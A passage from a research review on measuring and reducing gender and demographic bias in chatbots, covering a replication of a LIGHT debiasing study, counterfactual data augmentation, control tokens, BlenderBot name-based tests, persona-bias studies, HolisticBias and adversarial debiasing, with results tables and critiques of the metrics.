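The paper's appendix also helps separate Reddit's influence from the crowdworkers'. When the reference has only female words, the Reddit-trained network scores 53 percent without fine-tuning and 78 percent after fine-tuning on LIGHT. A model fine-tuned on ConvAI2, the gender-balanced dataset, scores 52 percent. About 70 percent of the gendered words on Reddit are male, but most of the increase in this group came with the crowdworkers' text.

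Eaton and Naghavi (2022) repeated the experiment and reported the results in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*. They used the new dialogues that Dinan and colleagues had released and wrote their own code for CDA and the control tokens. Emily Dinan told them which pre-trained network to use and sent them the training settings. Each model took 1.3 to 4.6 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

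| Model in the replication | Percent male bias where the reference has only female words | Percent male bias where the reference has only male words | Gendered words as % of all words where the reference has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.07 | 52.35 | 5.48 |
| CDA | 33.85 | 41.53 | 5.35 |
| New characters and dialogues | 40.88 | 53.53 | 5.94 |
| Control tokens | 4.70 | 94.37 | 0.69 |
| All three | 1.95 | 97.13 | 0.32 |

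The control tokens worked about as well as before, but the baseline looks like a different model. Its percent male bias is 42, compared with 78 for the original, and stays between 42 and 52 in all four groups. It also produced more replies with only female words (30 percent) than with only male words (20 percent), although LIGHT's test set has more than three times as many male-only replies as female-only ones.

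Eaton and Naghavi suggest two explanations. They trained each model until it stopped improving on held-out data and got higher F1 scores throughout, while Dinan and colleagues may have used a different stopping rule. They also suspect that Dinan and colleagues counted only some of the words on their list, although the original paper names the full list.

The word list seems the more likely cause. When the reference had no gendered words, the replication's baseline used more than twice as many as the original's, which a different stopping point probably would not cause. The CDA result also suggests a problem with the counting, because CDA should move a model toward 50 percent but here moved the figures from 42 to 34 and from 52 to 42. Eaton and Naghavi counted with a list of 1,049 words and swapped with a list of 421, so they may have counted many words that the program could not swap.

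The original figures support the claim that models amplify bias only for one model and one way of counting, and the replication does not reproduce it. If the crowdworkers' replies are anywhere near 73 percent male by the replication's count, its baseline *reduced* the imbalance. Eaton and Naghavi do not report that percentage, so their study can't show whether the baseline amplified or reduced the bias. They write that their results support the paper's main claims, which is fair for the two they tested, but those claims are about how well the tokens and the combined method control gendered words, not about amplification.

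### Were the new dialogues worth paying for?

Eaton and Naghavi also trained a model with CDA and control tokens but without the crowdsourced additions. Its F1 was 15.31, compared with 15.56 for the model with all three repairs, and its gendered-word figures were within about two points of that model's in every group. They conclude that the additions may not be worth the time and money.

They also tried a cheaper replacement. The model with CDA and control tokens wrote a reply at every point in the training dialogues. When its reply had no gendered words, or about as many male as female ones, they substituted it for the crowdworker's reply 90 percent of the time. They then trained a new model on the altered dialogues. Where the reference had no gendered words, 49.7 percent of the few gendered words this model used were male, compared with 43.5 percent for the model with all three repairs.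 The two models had about the same F1. They acknowledge that repeating the procedure could make the dialogues less coherent, because more of the text would come from a model each time.

The small loss in F1 is weak evidence about whether the new dialogues reduce stereotypes. F1 measures how closely a model's replies match LIGHT's original ones, and Dinan and colleagues commissioned the new dialogues to be unlike those. If a model learned from them that a queen might discuss a treaty instead of her embroidery, its F1 could fall, and the gendered-word counts would not detect the change. The replication shows that the new dialogues add little to the control over gendered words that CDA and the tokens already provide. Neither the replication nor the original study measured whether the new dialogues gave female characters better things to say.

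### From gendered words to stereotypes

Dinan and colleagues have a reasonable case for counting words. Counting takes little effort, and anyone with the same list can repeat it. It also catches real faults, such as a world full of kings and knights in which Abigail becomes a king. They present the word list as one option among many, and the token could equally record the output of a sexism classifier. They recommend a less binary measure of gender in future. They advise developers to address bias during data collection where possible, and to use methods like these on existing datasets.

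The results show that the method controls gendered words. They are much weaker evidence that it reduces stereotyping.

The main comparison favors the models with control tokens, because the token at test time comes from the reference reply. When the crowdworker used only female words, the model receives the token for female words only. A percent male bias of 7 in that group therefore shows that the model follows the token, but not that it is no longer biased toward men. When the crowdworker used only male words, the combined model scores 98, further from balance than the baseline's 90, and this counts as a success because it matches the reference. By the same estimate as before, the combined model's replies are about 75 percent male overall, which almost exactly matches the imbalance in the crowdworkers' replies because its tokens come from those replies.

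A deployed chatbot has no reference reply, so somebody has to choose the token. Dinan and colleagues tested this too, giving the combined model the same token in every conversation:

| Token used throughout | Gendered words as % of all words | Percent male bias | F1 on all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gendered words | 0.14 to 0.24 | 25 to 82 | 11.61 |
| Male words only | 6.27 to 7.22 | 96 to 98 | 10.6 |
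| Female words only | 4.77 to 5.84 | 7 to 16 | 10.57 |
| Both | 8.81 to 9.60 | 49 to 55 | 9.79 |

(The ranges cover the four groups of test conversations. The percent male bias in the top row varies so much because very few gendered words are left to count.) The method also works in this fairer test. The token for no gendered words removes nearly all of them, and F1 stays slightly above the baseline's 11.42. The token for both male and female words balances the two evenly, but it lowers F1 somewhat and produces far more gendered words than people normally use.

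But removing gendered words does not necessarily remove stereotypes. In LIGHT, the wife and the merchant exchange lines about cleaning that contain no gendered words, so CDA would add an exact copy of them. The control token would mark these lines as neutral, and a model told to avoid gendered words could produce similar ones.

The token for female words might also bring stereotypes with it, because the model learns whatever tends to accompany each token in the training data. If replies that mention women often mention housework, asking for female words may also produce more mentions of housework. CDA should weaken this link by putting women into scenes that workers wrote for men, which is a good reason to combine it with the tokens. Researchers could test this by comparing the ungendered words that the model uses with each token. The paper lists only the 20 most frequent words for each,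 mostly words like "sorry", "hear" and "sure".

The human evaluation measures more than the word count does, because evaluators could use any clue to guess a speaker's gender, including talk of housework. It is the paper's best evidence that the repairs affected more than the words on the list. But removing "king", "sir" and "my husband" would make gender harder to guess even if every other clue remained. Making a speaker's gender impossible to guess is also a different goal from giving female characters lives of their own, which was the purpose of the new personas.

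The drop in offensive replies may also have come simply from models using gendered words in fewer replies, whether or not they treat women better. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation*, Lau (2021) ran a safety classifier on four other crowdsourced dialogue datasets. The classifier flagged 3.9 percent of the replies without gendered words, 6.6 percent of those with only male words and 8.0 percent of those with only female words. Lau's figures don't show whether replies about women contain more abuse or whether the classifier reacts to the words themselves.

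Lau also tested more directly whether control tokens reduce stereotyping in the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot. All four tokens worked as expected. The token for no gendered words cut the share of replies containing a female word from 5.3 to 2.1 percent and the share containing a male word from 7.9 to 1.4 percent.

Lau then trained a version with twelve tokens. These also indicated whether a reply was a stereotype, the opposite of one, or unrelated to the conversation. The labels came from StereoSet, a crowdsourced test that pairs a stereotyped continuation of a text with one that goes against the stereotype. With the token for an unrelated reply without gendered words, the model's answers to StereoSet prompts contained no gendered words. Its preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations hardly changed. On the 60 test examples about gender, the model with four tokens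 leaned toward the anti-stereotypes by 33 percentage points, and the model with twelve by 31. Lau calls the effect inconclusive, partly because there were so few examples.

Lau also discusses problems with StereoSet. One item, about Morocco, pairs the stereotype that the place can be dangerous at night with a supposed anti-stereotype that praises the wine tasting.

In another experiment, Lau showed the chatbots tweets that a research dataset had labeled sexist and asked whether they were acceptable. A classifier judged that the ordinary BlenderBot agreed in 21 percent of cases, the model with four tokens in 44 percent and the model with twelve in 55 percent. The comparison is unreliable because, when Lau checked 200 answers from each model by hand, the classifier was right about 70 percent of the time for the models with tokens but only 39 percent for BlenderBot, where random guessing among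 the three options would score 33 percent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the tokens made the chatbot more sexist. It doesn't show an improvement either, although the same training had clearly reduced the gendered words.

### Later tests of counterfactual data augmentation

CDA is still in use, and newer studies have examined its drawbacks more closely. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) applied it to news commentary, using a word list from the same source as LIGHT's. They fine-tuned five language models on the augmented text and tested them on the gender examples in StereoSet. The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which a model ranks the stereotyped continuation above the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language modeling score is the percentage in which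 it ranks a meaningful continuation above a meaningless one, so higher is better.

| Model and training | Stereotype score | Language modeling score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no repair | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| BERT, CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| BERT, CDA with rewriting | 57.75 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, no repair | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, CDA with rewriting | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Plain CDA lowered BERT's stereotype score by only 1.4 points, while its language modeling score fell by 11.5. GPT-2's stereotype score fell more and its language modeling score fell less. Parihar and colleagues attribute the drop in language modeling scores to the swapped sentences, which can be too simple and unlike the models' original training text. They therefore used a larger model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the 30 percent of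 rewritten sentences for which the smaller model's uncertainty about meaning was highest. This avoided most of the drop and lowered the stereotype scores slightly further.

On some practical tasks, rewriting made little difference to bias. The two kinds of CDA performed about the same on a test of whether a model recognizes people's occupations equally well from biographies of men and women. None of the tests involved conversation. The newest of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, has about a billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to the much larger models behind current chatbots.

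Rewriting sentences with a language model doesn't always reduce bias more than simply swapping gendered words. In a classification task in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), the baseline's accuracy differed by 7.2 percentage points between examples about men and examples about women. Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronouns swapped cut the gap to 0.7 points, with a small loss in overall accuracy. Adding examples written by a language model cut the gap only to 1.9 points. Clumsy sentences matter less for a classifier, as long as the gender cue stops predicting the answer, than for a chatbot, which learns to write from them.

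*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests a related method earlier in training, on the text a small language model first learns from. A second model rewrites this text and randomly changes references to people's gender and race. This reduced bias more than CDA did, and the language model's performance rose slightly instead of falling. The paper suggests that the rewriting helped because it varied the wording more and covered more than gender. It also mentions that performance may have risen because the second model corrected the word order of some badly written sentences.

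## Names and personas in BlenderBot

Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, used first names to test whether chatbots, mostly BlenderBot, talk differently to women than to men. Counting gendered words can't show this, because it measures only how often a chatbot mentions men and women.

BlenderBot was trained on Reddit and then on four crowdsourced datasets: ConvAI2, Empathetic Dialogues, Wizard of Wikipedia and Blended Skill Talk. Crowdworkers wrote Blended Skill Talk to combine the skills that the other three cover separately. One worker in each pair saw replies suggested by models trained on those three datasets, and some of the crowdworkers' text is an edited version of these suggestions. In a sample conversation from Roller and colleagues, for example, the worker takes a suggestion about relaxing after a hard day at work and edits it to mention gaming.

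In one exchange that Smith and Williams print, BlenderBot's persona is a mother of three who works as an officer, but BlenderBot introduces itself as "a stay at home mom with three kids". "Mom" fits the persona, so the stereotype is in leaving out her job.

### Conversations that start with a name

Each test conversation was a self-chat, in which two copies of the same model talked to each other. Speaker A always opened with "Hi! My name is [NAME]." The name came from a list of 383 names sorted by gender, and each copy also received a random persona from Blended Skill Talk. The two then took six turns each. The researchers generated about 920,000 of these conversations per model. Because they assigned personas at random, women's names were no more likely than men's names to be paired with a nurse persona. A consistent difference between conversations with women's names and those with men's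 names therefore had to come from the model's associations with the names.

Smith and Williams define bias as any measurable difference in the distribution of words or content between groups. This definition is very broad and counts "broccoli", which came up more often after women's names, in the same way as "unemployed", which came up more often after men's. They acknowledge that some people may want a chatbot to respond to their identity and may feel erased if it doesn't, but they aimed for a chatbot that assumes nothing from a name.

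They used two main measures. The first relies on the gender classifier from *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, which learned partly from LIGHT and ConvAI2. For Speaker A's lines, the classifier guesses the gender of the speaker, and for Speaker B's lines, the gender of the person addressed. The score is

classifier bias = percentage of guesses that match the gender of Speaker A's name − 50

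The largest BlenderBot tested scores 1.40, meaning the classifier's guess matches in 514 of every 1,000 lines, compared with 500 for coin flips. The effect on a single conversation is tiny, but it could add up over millions of users. A score near zero could mean either that the lines contain no trace of gender or that the classifier fails to recognize it.

The second measure compares word use directly. The researchers sorted the model's vocabulary by how much more often each word appeared after women's names than after men's, and divided it into six groups that each made up a sixth of the text. They then combined the relative differences *d* for the six groups:

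word-use difference = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

The same BlenderBot overused words in the most female group by 5.9 percent after women's names and words in the most male group by 7.6 percent after men's names. Its total score is 0.098. Because the words are sorted into groups using each model's own conversations, chance differences add to the score, and even an unbiased model would score slightly above zero.

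### Jobs, model size and remarks about names

The words most overused after women's names included "mom", "waitress", "mall", "fashion" and "romance". After men's names they included "salesman", "finance", "fisherman", "poker" and "engineering". Both lists also included words with no obvious link to a stereotype, such as "snow" and "planet".

Classifier bias was higher for names more strongly linked to one gender. It was 0.15 for names that are fairly mixed in US records and 1.53 for names that belong to one gender more than 99 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the score reflects the gender of the names rather than quirks of a few names.

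Smith and Williams also looked for occupations that came up spontaneously. Receptionists and nutritionists appeared more often after women's names, and electricians and plumbers after men's. These associations roughly match the US workforce but can still be wrong for an individual. Most occupations appeared more often after men's names.

They also fine-tuned DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit comments, on ConvAI2 and ran the same tests on it and on smaller versions of BlenderBot. The last column shows how often a model preferred the stereotyped sentence in StereoSet's gender pairs.

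| Model | Parameters | Classifier bias | Correlation between occupations mentioned and US workforce | StereoSet, points above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 2.7 billion | 1.40 | 0.58 | 13.8 |
| BlenderBot | 400 million | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| BlenderBot | 90 million | 0.57 | 0.02 | 9.4 |
| DialoGPT | 345 million | 0.57 | 0.23 | not reported |

The paper concludes that larger models tend to be more biased. The largest model has the highest score on every measure, but the smallest beats the middle one on two of the three. The models also differ in more than size, because the researchers trained the 400-million-parameter version to imitate the largest. The occupation figures exaggerate the trend somewhat. When an occupation never appeared in a smaller model's output, the researchers entered it as evenly split between the genders, which pulls that model's correlation toward zero.

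A small model may also score low on bias simply because its replies depend little on what the other speaker has said, so Sarah and Josh get much the same conversation whatever the model associates with their names. Similarly, bias was strongest right after the introduction and faded over the following turns, as the conversation moved away from the name.

For race and ethnicity, Smith and Williams used 732 names common among Asian American and Pacific Islander (AAPI), Black, Hispanic or white people. Speaker B often replied with a remark about the name. Of the replies with "interesting name", 64 percent went to AAPI names, 35 percent to Black names and almost none to white names. Of the replies with "pretty name", 57 percent went to Black names and 7 percent to white names. Somebody who hears every time that her name is interesting also learns that it is unusual, even though none of these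 remarks is an insult. In one conversation, BlenderBot asks Latonya whether her name is Latoya and then says it has never heard of anyone called that.

Two of the most lopsided phrases are mostly explained by single names. The paper's appendix traces more than 90 percent of all uses of "real name" to the name Prince, which made BlenderBot ask about the musician Prince Rogers Nelson. This explains why Black names received 96 percent of the replies with that phrase, which could otherwise suggest that BlenderBot doubted the names were real. White names received 92 percent of the replies with "that name", mostly because BlenderBot answered "Hi! My name is Martha" by demanding, in capitals, to know why Speaker A had said that name. The researchers call this a quirk of training. The reply closely resembles a line from the 2016 film *Batman v Superman* that became a running joke online, so it probably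 came from Reddit.

A single name can therefore produce what looks like a racial pattern. The researchers give this explanation only for "real name" and "that name". Counting how many different names drew each of the other phrases would show whether those patterns are more general. The ten phrases in the paper were also the ten most unevenly distributed, so extreme figures are expected.

### Name scrambling, control tokens and unlikelihood training

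Smith and Williams tried three ways of reducing gender bias in the largest BlenderBot. Each involved fine-tuning it on its own name-based self-chats.

Name scrambling, the simplest method, replaces Speaker A's name with a random one from the list and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. A chat that began with Sarah and turned to the mall may now begin with Josh. The method is related to CDA but doesn't need word pairs, which would make little sense for names because there is no reason to pair Danielle with Josh rather than James. After scrambling, a name no longer predicts the topic, but the topics are as common as before.

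The researchers also used control tokens, which they assigned in two ways. In one version, a line got a token for male or female if the gender classifier was more than 55 percent confident, and otherwise a token for neutral. The other version relied on word statistics. For each word, they computed

R = frequency in conversations with names of the given gender / frequency in all conversations

and then averaged R over the words in a line. Lines that averaged above 1.008 got a token for biased, and the rest got one for unbiased. When generating new conversations, they requested neutral or unbiased lines.

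Unlikelihood training changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the word that actually comes next. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of chosen unwanted words:

loss = −log p(x) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

Here *x* is the next word in the training text, each *c* is an unwanted word, *p* is the probability the model gives to a word, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "mall" is unwanted and α is 1. The penalty is 0.01 when the model gives "mall" a probability of 0.01, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.9. The penalty is therefore negligible for words the model was already unlikely to use.

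Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, devised unlikelihood training to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next word, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. They penalized words that had already appeared. Smith and Williams instead penalized words that appeared too often after names of one gender, with a larger penalty for those more heavily overused.

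They tried the method at two levels. The token-level version penalizes overused words where they occur in the training conversations. When the correct next word is also an overused one, the first part of the loss promotes it and the second part suppresses it. Welleck and colleagues had excluded the correct next word from the penalty. The sequence-level version targets the model's own overuse more directly. The model generates a continuation from a random point in a conversation, and training penalizes the overused words in that continuation.

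### Where the measures disagree

The table below gives the results for the largest BlenderBot. "Stated gender" is classifier bias in conversations where Speaker A opened with a description such as "Hi! I am an elderly woman" instead of a name.

| Training | Classifier bias, names | Word-use difference, names | Classifier bias, stated gender | StereoSet, points above 50 | Offensive lines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
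| Original BlenderBot | 1.40 | 0.098 | 2.92 | 13.8 | 0.23 |
| Unaltered self-chats | 1.10 | 0.103 | 2.47 | 8.4 | 0.19 |
| Name scrambling | 0.15 | 0.035 | 2.32 | 6.7 | 0.18 |
| Control tokens, gender classifier | 0.89 | 0.215 | 2.85 | 8.1 | 0.29 |
| Control tokens, word statistics | 0.12 | 0.150 | 1.75 | 6.7 | 0.21 |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 1.10 | 0.108 | 1.99 | 6.3 | 0.18 |
| Unlikelihood, sequence-level | 0.34 | 0.074 | 1.26 | 9.8 | 0.35 |

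The second row is the best baseline because that model was trained further on its own conversations without any attempt to remove bias. Its classifier bias still fell from 1.40 to 1.10. The researchers used a faster search method for all the retrained models than for the original, so the search may explain part of any difference from the top row. Compared with the second row, token-level unlikelihood did not reduce classifier bias after names.

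Control tokens based on word statistics have the lowest average classifier bias, 0.12, but only because a positive and a negative score partly cancel. Speaker A's lines scored 0.50 and Speaker B's scored −0.20, which means the classifier was wrong slightly more often than right on Speaker B's lines. With name scrambling, the scores were 0.17 and 0.13. If the minus sign is ignored, these control tokens average about 0.34, the same as sequence-level unlikelihood, and name scrambling is clearly best.

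The same control tokens also raised the word-use difference from 0.098 to 0.150. Smith and Williams suggest that control tokens are an indirect method, because the model has to infer which features of a line go with each token. The way they labeled the lines may also have contributed. If "mall" appears 30 times per million words after women's names and 10 times after men's, or 20 times overall, its R is 1.5 in a woman's conversation and 0.5 in a man's. Mentioning the mall then pushes a line toward the biased label if Speaker A is Sarah, but toward the unbiased label if he is Josh. A model trained on these labels could learn to talk about malls with Josh, which would produce a new difference in word use and explain the negative score for Speaker B. The labeling can't explain why the tokens based on the gender classifier raised the word-use difference even more, to 0.215, since those had a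 separate label for each gender.

Stated gender is a better test of whether the repairs generalize, because the training conversations all began with names. On this test, name scrambling only reduced the bias from the baseline's 2.47 to 2.32. This is expected, because scrambling teaches the model that Sarah and Josh can have the same conversations but doesn't change the association between "woman" and shopping. Sequence-level unlikelihood, which penalizes the overused words themselves, reduced the bias most, to 1.26.

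But sequence-level unlikelihood did worst of the six retrained models on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, another crowdsourced set of more and less stereotyped sentences. On StereoSet, it did worse than the baseline. These tests are small (497 and 262 pairs), so gaps of a point or two mean little. Still, a model can change what it writes in conversation without much change in how it ranks sentences other people wrote. The two kinds of results are compatible, but a developer using only one kind of test would choose a different method from a developer using only the other.

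The methods did not clearly reduce offensiveness, and most had little effect on it. All the models gave offensive replies less than half a percent of the time, and sequence-level unlikelihood, the best method for stated gender, had the highest rate. In the LIGHT experiments, by contrast, offensive replies had fallen along with gendered words.

Name scrambling also reduced differences by race, although the names in its training list were sorted only by gender. Across the eight combinations of gender and racial or ethnic group, the difference in word use fell from 0.145 to 0.043, while training on unaltered self-chats raised it to 0.254. The researchers compared these groups only by word use because they decided against building a classifier to guess a speaker's race, which could be abused.

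Finally, crowdworkers compared each of the three best models with the original. They slightly preferred the model with control tokens based on word statistics, choosing its Speaker A for a long conversation 56 percent of the time. They found the sequence-level unlikelihood model a little less human, choosing its Speaker A 44 percent of the time. Name scrambling made no significant difference.

The workers also rated their agreement with statements about equality. About a quarter leaned toward agreeing that "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." This is rare direct evidence about the attitudes of Mechanical Turk workers, though these workers rated conversations rather than writing them. Some may also have agreed with statements regardless of content, since those who most favored the statement that group equality should not be the primary goal still gave an average of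 5.2 out of 7 to the statement that it should be the ideal. Workers who favored equality most and least gave the chatbots similar ratings.

None of these results can separate Reddit's bias from the crowdworkers'. The reply to Martha points to Reddit, but the officer who became a stay-at-home mother could come from either. The DialoGPT results don't help, because that model had also been trained on both by the time of the test. The obvious way to separate the two would be to run the name test on BlenderBot before and after its fine-tuning, as Dinan and colleagues did with gendered words on LIGHT, but Smith and Williams started from the finished chatbot.

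### Giving the chatbot a demographic persona

Speaker A's lines show how BlenderBot talks when it plays someone called Sarah. *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems* examines this kind of role-play more directly. It gave the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot and DialoGPT one of 17 personas, each a single sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am a lower class person", and ran four tests on the models.

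The first test checks for offensive replies to 2,500 prompts. The second uses insults of the form "[group] are [offensive adjective]", and a positive reply fails. The third uses statements that members of a group can have a given occupation, and a negative reply fails. The fourth uses questions such as "What is the chef's name?", and any reply with a gendered pronoun fails. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed and the range across the 17 personas.

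| Test | BlenderBot, no persona | BlenderBot, personas | DialoGPT, no persona | DialoGPT, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 92.7 | 80.8–96.2 | 88.9 | 92.5–96.5 |
| Agreement with insults | 75.4 | 75.3–87.6 | 68.9 | 70.6–75.7 |
| Occupations | 69.3 | 75.4–89.2 | 91.7 | 91.6–94.8 |
| Gendered pronouns | 35.9 | 87.3–97.7 | 60.2 | 80.7–93.1 |

On average, both chatbots did better with any of the personas than without one. Much of the improvement came from the pronoun test, where it may not mean much. Without a persona, BlenderBot answered the question about the chef with "I don't know his name". With one, it said that it didn't know the chef and wasn't a good cook. The paper's explanation is that a persona lets the model steer the conversation toward itself and away from its default associations.

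Another possibility is that almost any persona would have helped. Both chatbots had been fine-tuned on crowdsourced conversations that came with personas, so an input without one was unlike their fine-tuning data. The study didn't include a persona without demographic content, such as "I like basketball", which would have shown whether that content mattered.

DialoGPT scored better on offensiveness with every persona, but BlenderBot scored worse with 13 of the 17. BlenderBot did worst as "a Black person", with a pass rate of 80.8 percent, compared with 90.5 percent as "an African American person". Since the two names refer to largely the same group, the gap of almost ten points suggests that wording matters a good deal. The paper suggests that the offensiveness classifier may be responsible, because it may flag a phrase like "I have many black friends" regardless of who is speaking.

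In *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to 162 personas, including named people, and to three newer models (ChatGPT, Alpaca and Vicuna). They kept the offensiveness test and added others, including whether a chatbot continues a toxic text and whether it agrees with stereotypes from StereoSet. They concluded that personas do not reduce harm. Across BlenderBot and the three newer models, the average pass rate for toxic continuations fell from 87.6 percent without a persona to 83.1 percent with one. Average pass rates on the other four tests changed by about a point or less, and two of them rose with personas.

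This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to. Wan and colleagues left out the occupation and pronoun tests, where a persona had helped BlenderBot the most. They too found a small average benefit on offensiveness, the only test that both studies used in nearly the same form.

Their main interest was in how much the choice of persona matters. They measured this by the variance of the pass rates across personas, averaged over the five tests:

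Macro HDS = (1/5) Σᵢ Varⱼ(Sᵢ(M, pⱼ))

HDS stands for harmful difference score, and Sᵢ(M, pⱼ) is the pass rate of model *M* on test *i* with persona *j*. ChatGPT had the highest HDS and Vicuna the lowest. For BlenderBot, ChatGPT and Vicuna, agreement with stereotypes varied more between personas than any other behavior did.

A high score does not always indicate prejudice. The personas include Adolf Hitler alongside doctors and mathematicians, and a chatbot that imitates all of them well will say more hateful things as Hitler, so ChatGPT's high variance may partly reflect more accurate imitation. The study also reports the variance within categories such as race, which is easier to interpret because there is no good reason for a chatbot to be more offensive as a person of one race than of another. The sentiment classifier for stereotypes also adds noise because it treats a positive reply as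 agreement, although a reply can be cheerful without endorsing anything.

### HolisticBias

*I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) extended these tests to many more kinds of people. Its dataset, HolisticBias, contains 594 descriptors on 13 demographic axes, compiled with the help of people from the groups concerned. Combining the descriptors with nouns and 26 sentence templates produces nearly half a million sentences, such as "Hi! I'm a Deaf grandmother." In their 2025 survey of fairness datasets, Zhang and colleagues call it a foundational resource and note that it covers neurodiversity, social class and language background as well as race and gender.

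The paper's title is a chatbot's reply, polite in itself but a poor answer to somebody who has only mentioned being Deaf. To detect such differences, the researchers had a classifier estimate the style of each reply, for example how sympathetic, curious or hateful it was. They then calculated how much the styles varied between descriptors:

Full Gen Bias = (1/T) Σₜ Σₛ Varₐ( p̄(s | t, d) )

*T* is the number of templates, and p̄(s | t, d) is the average probability of style *s* in replies to template *t* with descriptor *d*. The variance is across descriptors. If a chatbot responded to everyone in the same mix of styles, the score would be zero. A second measure, Likelihood Bias, applies to language models that aren't holding a conversation. It is the share of descriptor pairs on an axis for which a model assigns significantly different probabilities to the resulting sentences.

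With Full Gen Bias, nobody has to decide in advance which stereotypes to look for. But it counts every difference in style as bias, including differences that most people would want. For example, a speaker who says she was recently widowed may welcome sympathy that would be absurd toward someone who says he is left-handed.

To reduce the differences, the researchers labeled replies as biased if their style leaned toward what was typical for their descriptor, fine-tuned the chatbots with control tokens for biased and unbiased replies, and then requested unbiased ones. Full Gen Bias fell by 24 percent for BlenderBot 2.0, a later version that can search the internet, and by 13 percent for DialoGPT. The training also made replies vary more between descriptors in how much hate and envy they expressed, caused some to just repeat what the other speaker had said, and raised the share that a classifier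 flagged as offensive from 13.0 to 14.2 percent.

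## Training a chatbot against a gender detector

Debiased-Chat trains a chatbot against a second model that tries to detect gender in the chatbot's replies. In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) changed the training objective and left the training conversations as they were. The conversations come from Twitter and Reddit, so the study tests the technique but gives no direct evidence about crowdworkers. This kind of adversarial learning is unrelated to filtering algorithms such as AFLite.

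### A fairness test with paired messages

Several of the same researchers had proposed a definition of fairness a year earlier. Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, took Twitter messages that contained gendered words and made a copy of each with those words swapped, so that "he" became "she". The chatbot *D* replies to both messages, and a measure *M* turns each reply into a number, such as 1 if a safety classifier labels it offensive and 0 if not. The chatbot is fair to groups *A* and *B* on that measure if the expected scores are equal:

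E[ M(D(C_A)) ] = E[ M(D(C_B)) ]

Here C_A is a message about group *A*, and C_B is the same message about group *B*. Two samples will rarely have exactly the same average, so the researchers used a Z-test to check whether the gap was larger than chance would explain:

Z = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(S_A²/n + S_B²/n)

The x̄ terms are the average scores, the S² terms are their variances, and *n* is the number of pairs. If Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the chatbot counts as unfair, because a gap that large between the averages would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

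The researchers trained two chatbots on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and tested each on 300,000 pairs. One is a generative model that writes its replies word by word, and the other is a retrieval model that picks them from 500,000 existing tweets.

| Measure | Generative, male messages | Generative, female messages | Retrieval, male messages | Retrieval, female messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
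| Offensive replies (%) | 36.8 | 40.1 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Strongly positive replies (%) | 2.62 | 2.53 | 11.68 | 10.88 |
| Strongly negative replies (%) | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 | 35.1 | 137.8 | 146.6 |

Every gap is in the stereotypical direction, and only the generative model's gap in career words could easily be due to chance. But with 300,000 pairs, a difference of a quarter of a percentage point in offensive replies would be statistically significant, so the size of a gap matters more than its significance. The largest relative gaps are in the generative model's replies to messages about women, which were strongly negative 61 percent more often and contained 62 percent more family words than its replies to messages about men.

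Because the definition compares averages, unfair treatment in one direction can cancel unfair treatment in the other. A chatbot that insults everybody also passes.

The word lists can themselves create gaps. For a similar test of race, the researchers replaced standard English words with African American English ones, such as "cool" with "sick" or "ill" and "a lot" with "mad". All three replacements are also on their list of unpleasant words, while "friend", "family" and "rich", which they replaced, are on the list of pleasant ones. A chatbot that merely echoed the user's vocabulary would therefore look prejudiced. This may partly explain why the generative model's use of unpleasant words rose from 81 to 134 per 1,000 replies.

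### Two simpler repairs

Liu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce bias in the generative model in 2019. One was CDA, which adds gender-swapped copies of the training examples. It cut the gap in offensive replies from 3.3 to 1.5 percentage points but roughly doubled the small gap in positive replies.

The other repair, word-embedding regularization, changes how the model represents words. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar embeddings have similar effects on its output. The repair adds a penalty for the distance between the embeddings of paired words:

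loss = original loss + k Σ ‖e(w) − e(w′)‖

Here *w* and *w′* are a pair such as "he" and "she", *e* is a word's embedding, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. Training moves the two embeddings together until the model can barely distinguish the two words in a message. Every measured gap between male and female messages fell to zero. The researchers noted a drawback: the model tends to reply similarly to male and female messages even where a difference would be reasonable.

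### Separating "actress" from "jealous"

Debiased-Chat is an attempt to keep the reasonable differences. Its designers define unbiased gender features as gendered terms and other words that people specifically use for one gender, such as "actress" in a sentence about a woman. Biased features are insults, emotional expressions and stereotyped words that go with one gender. In their example, a chatbot replies to a tweet about someone who would love to set foot on a certain floor. It writes that it expects him to be "a great guest" when the tweet is about a man, but that it is sure she's "a little jealous" when the tweet is about a woman.

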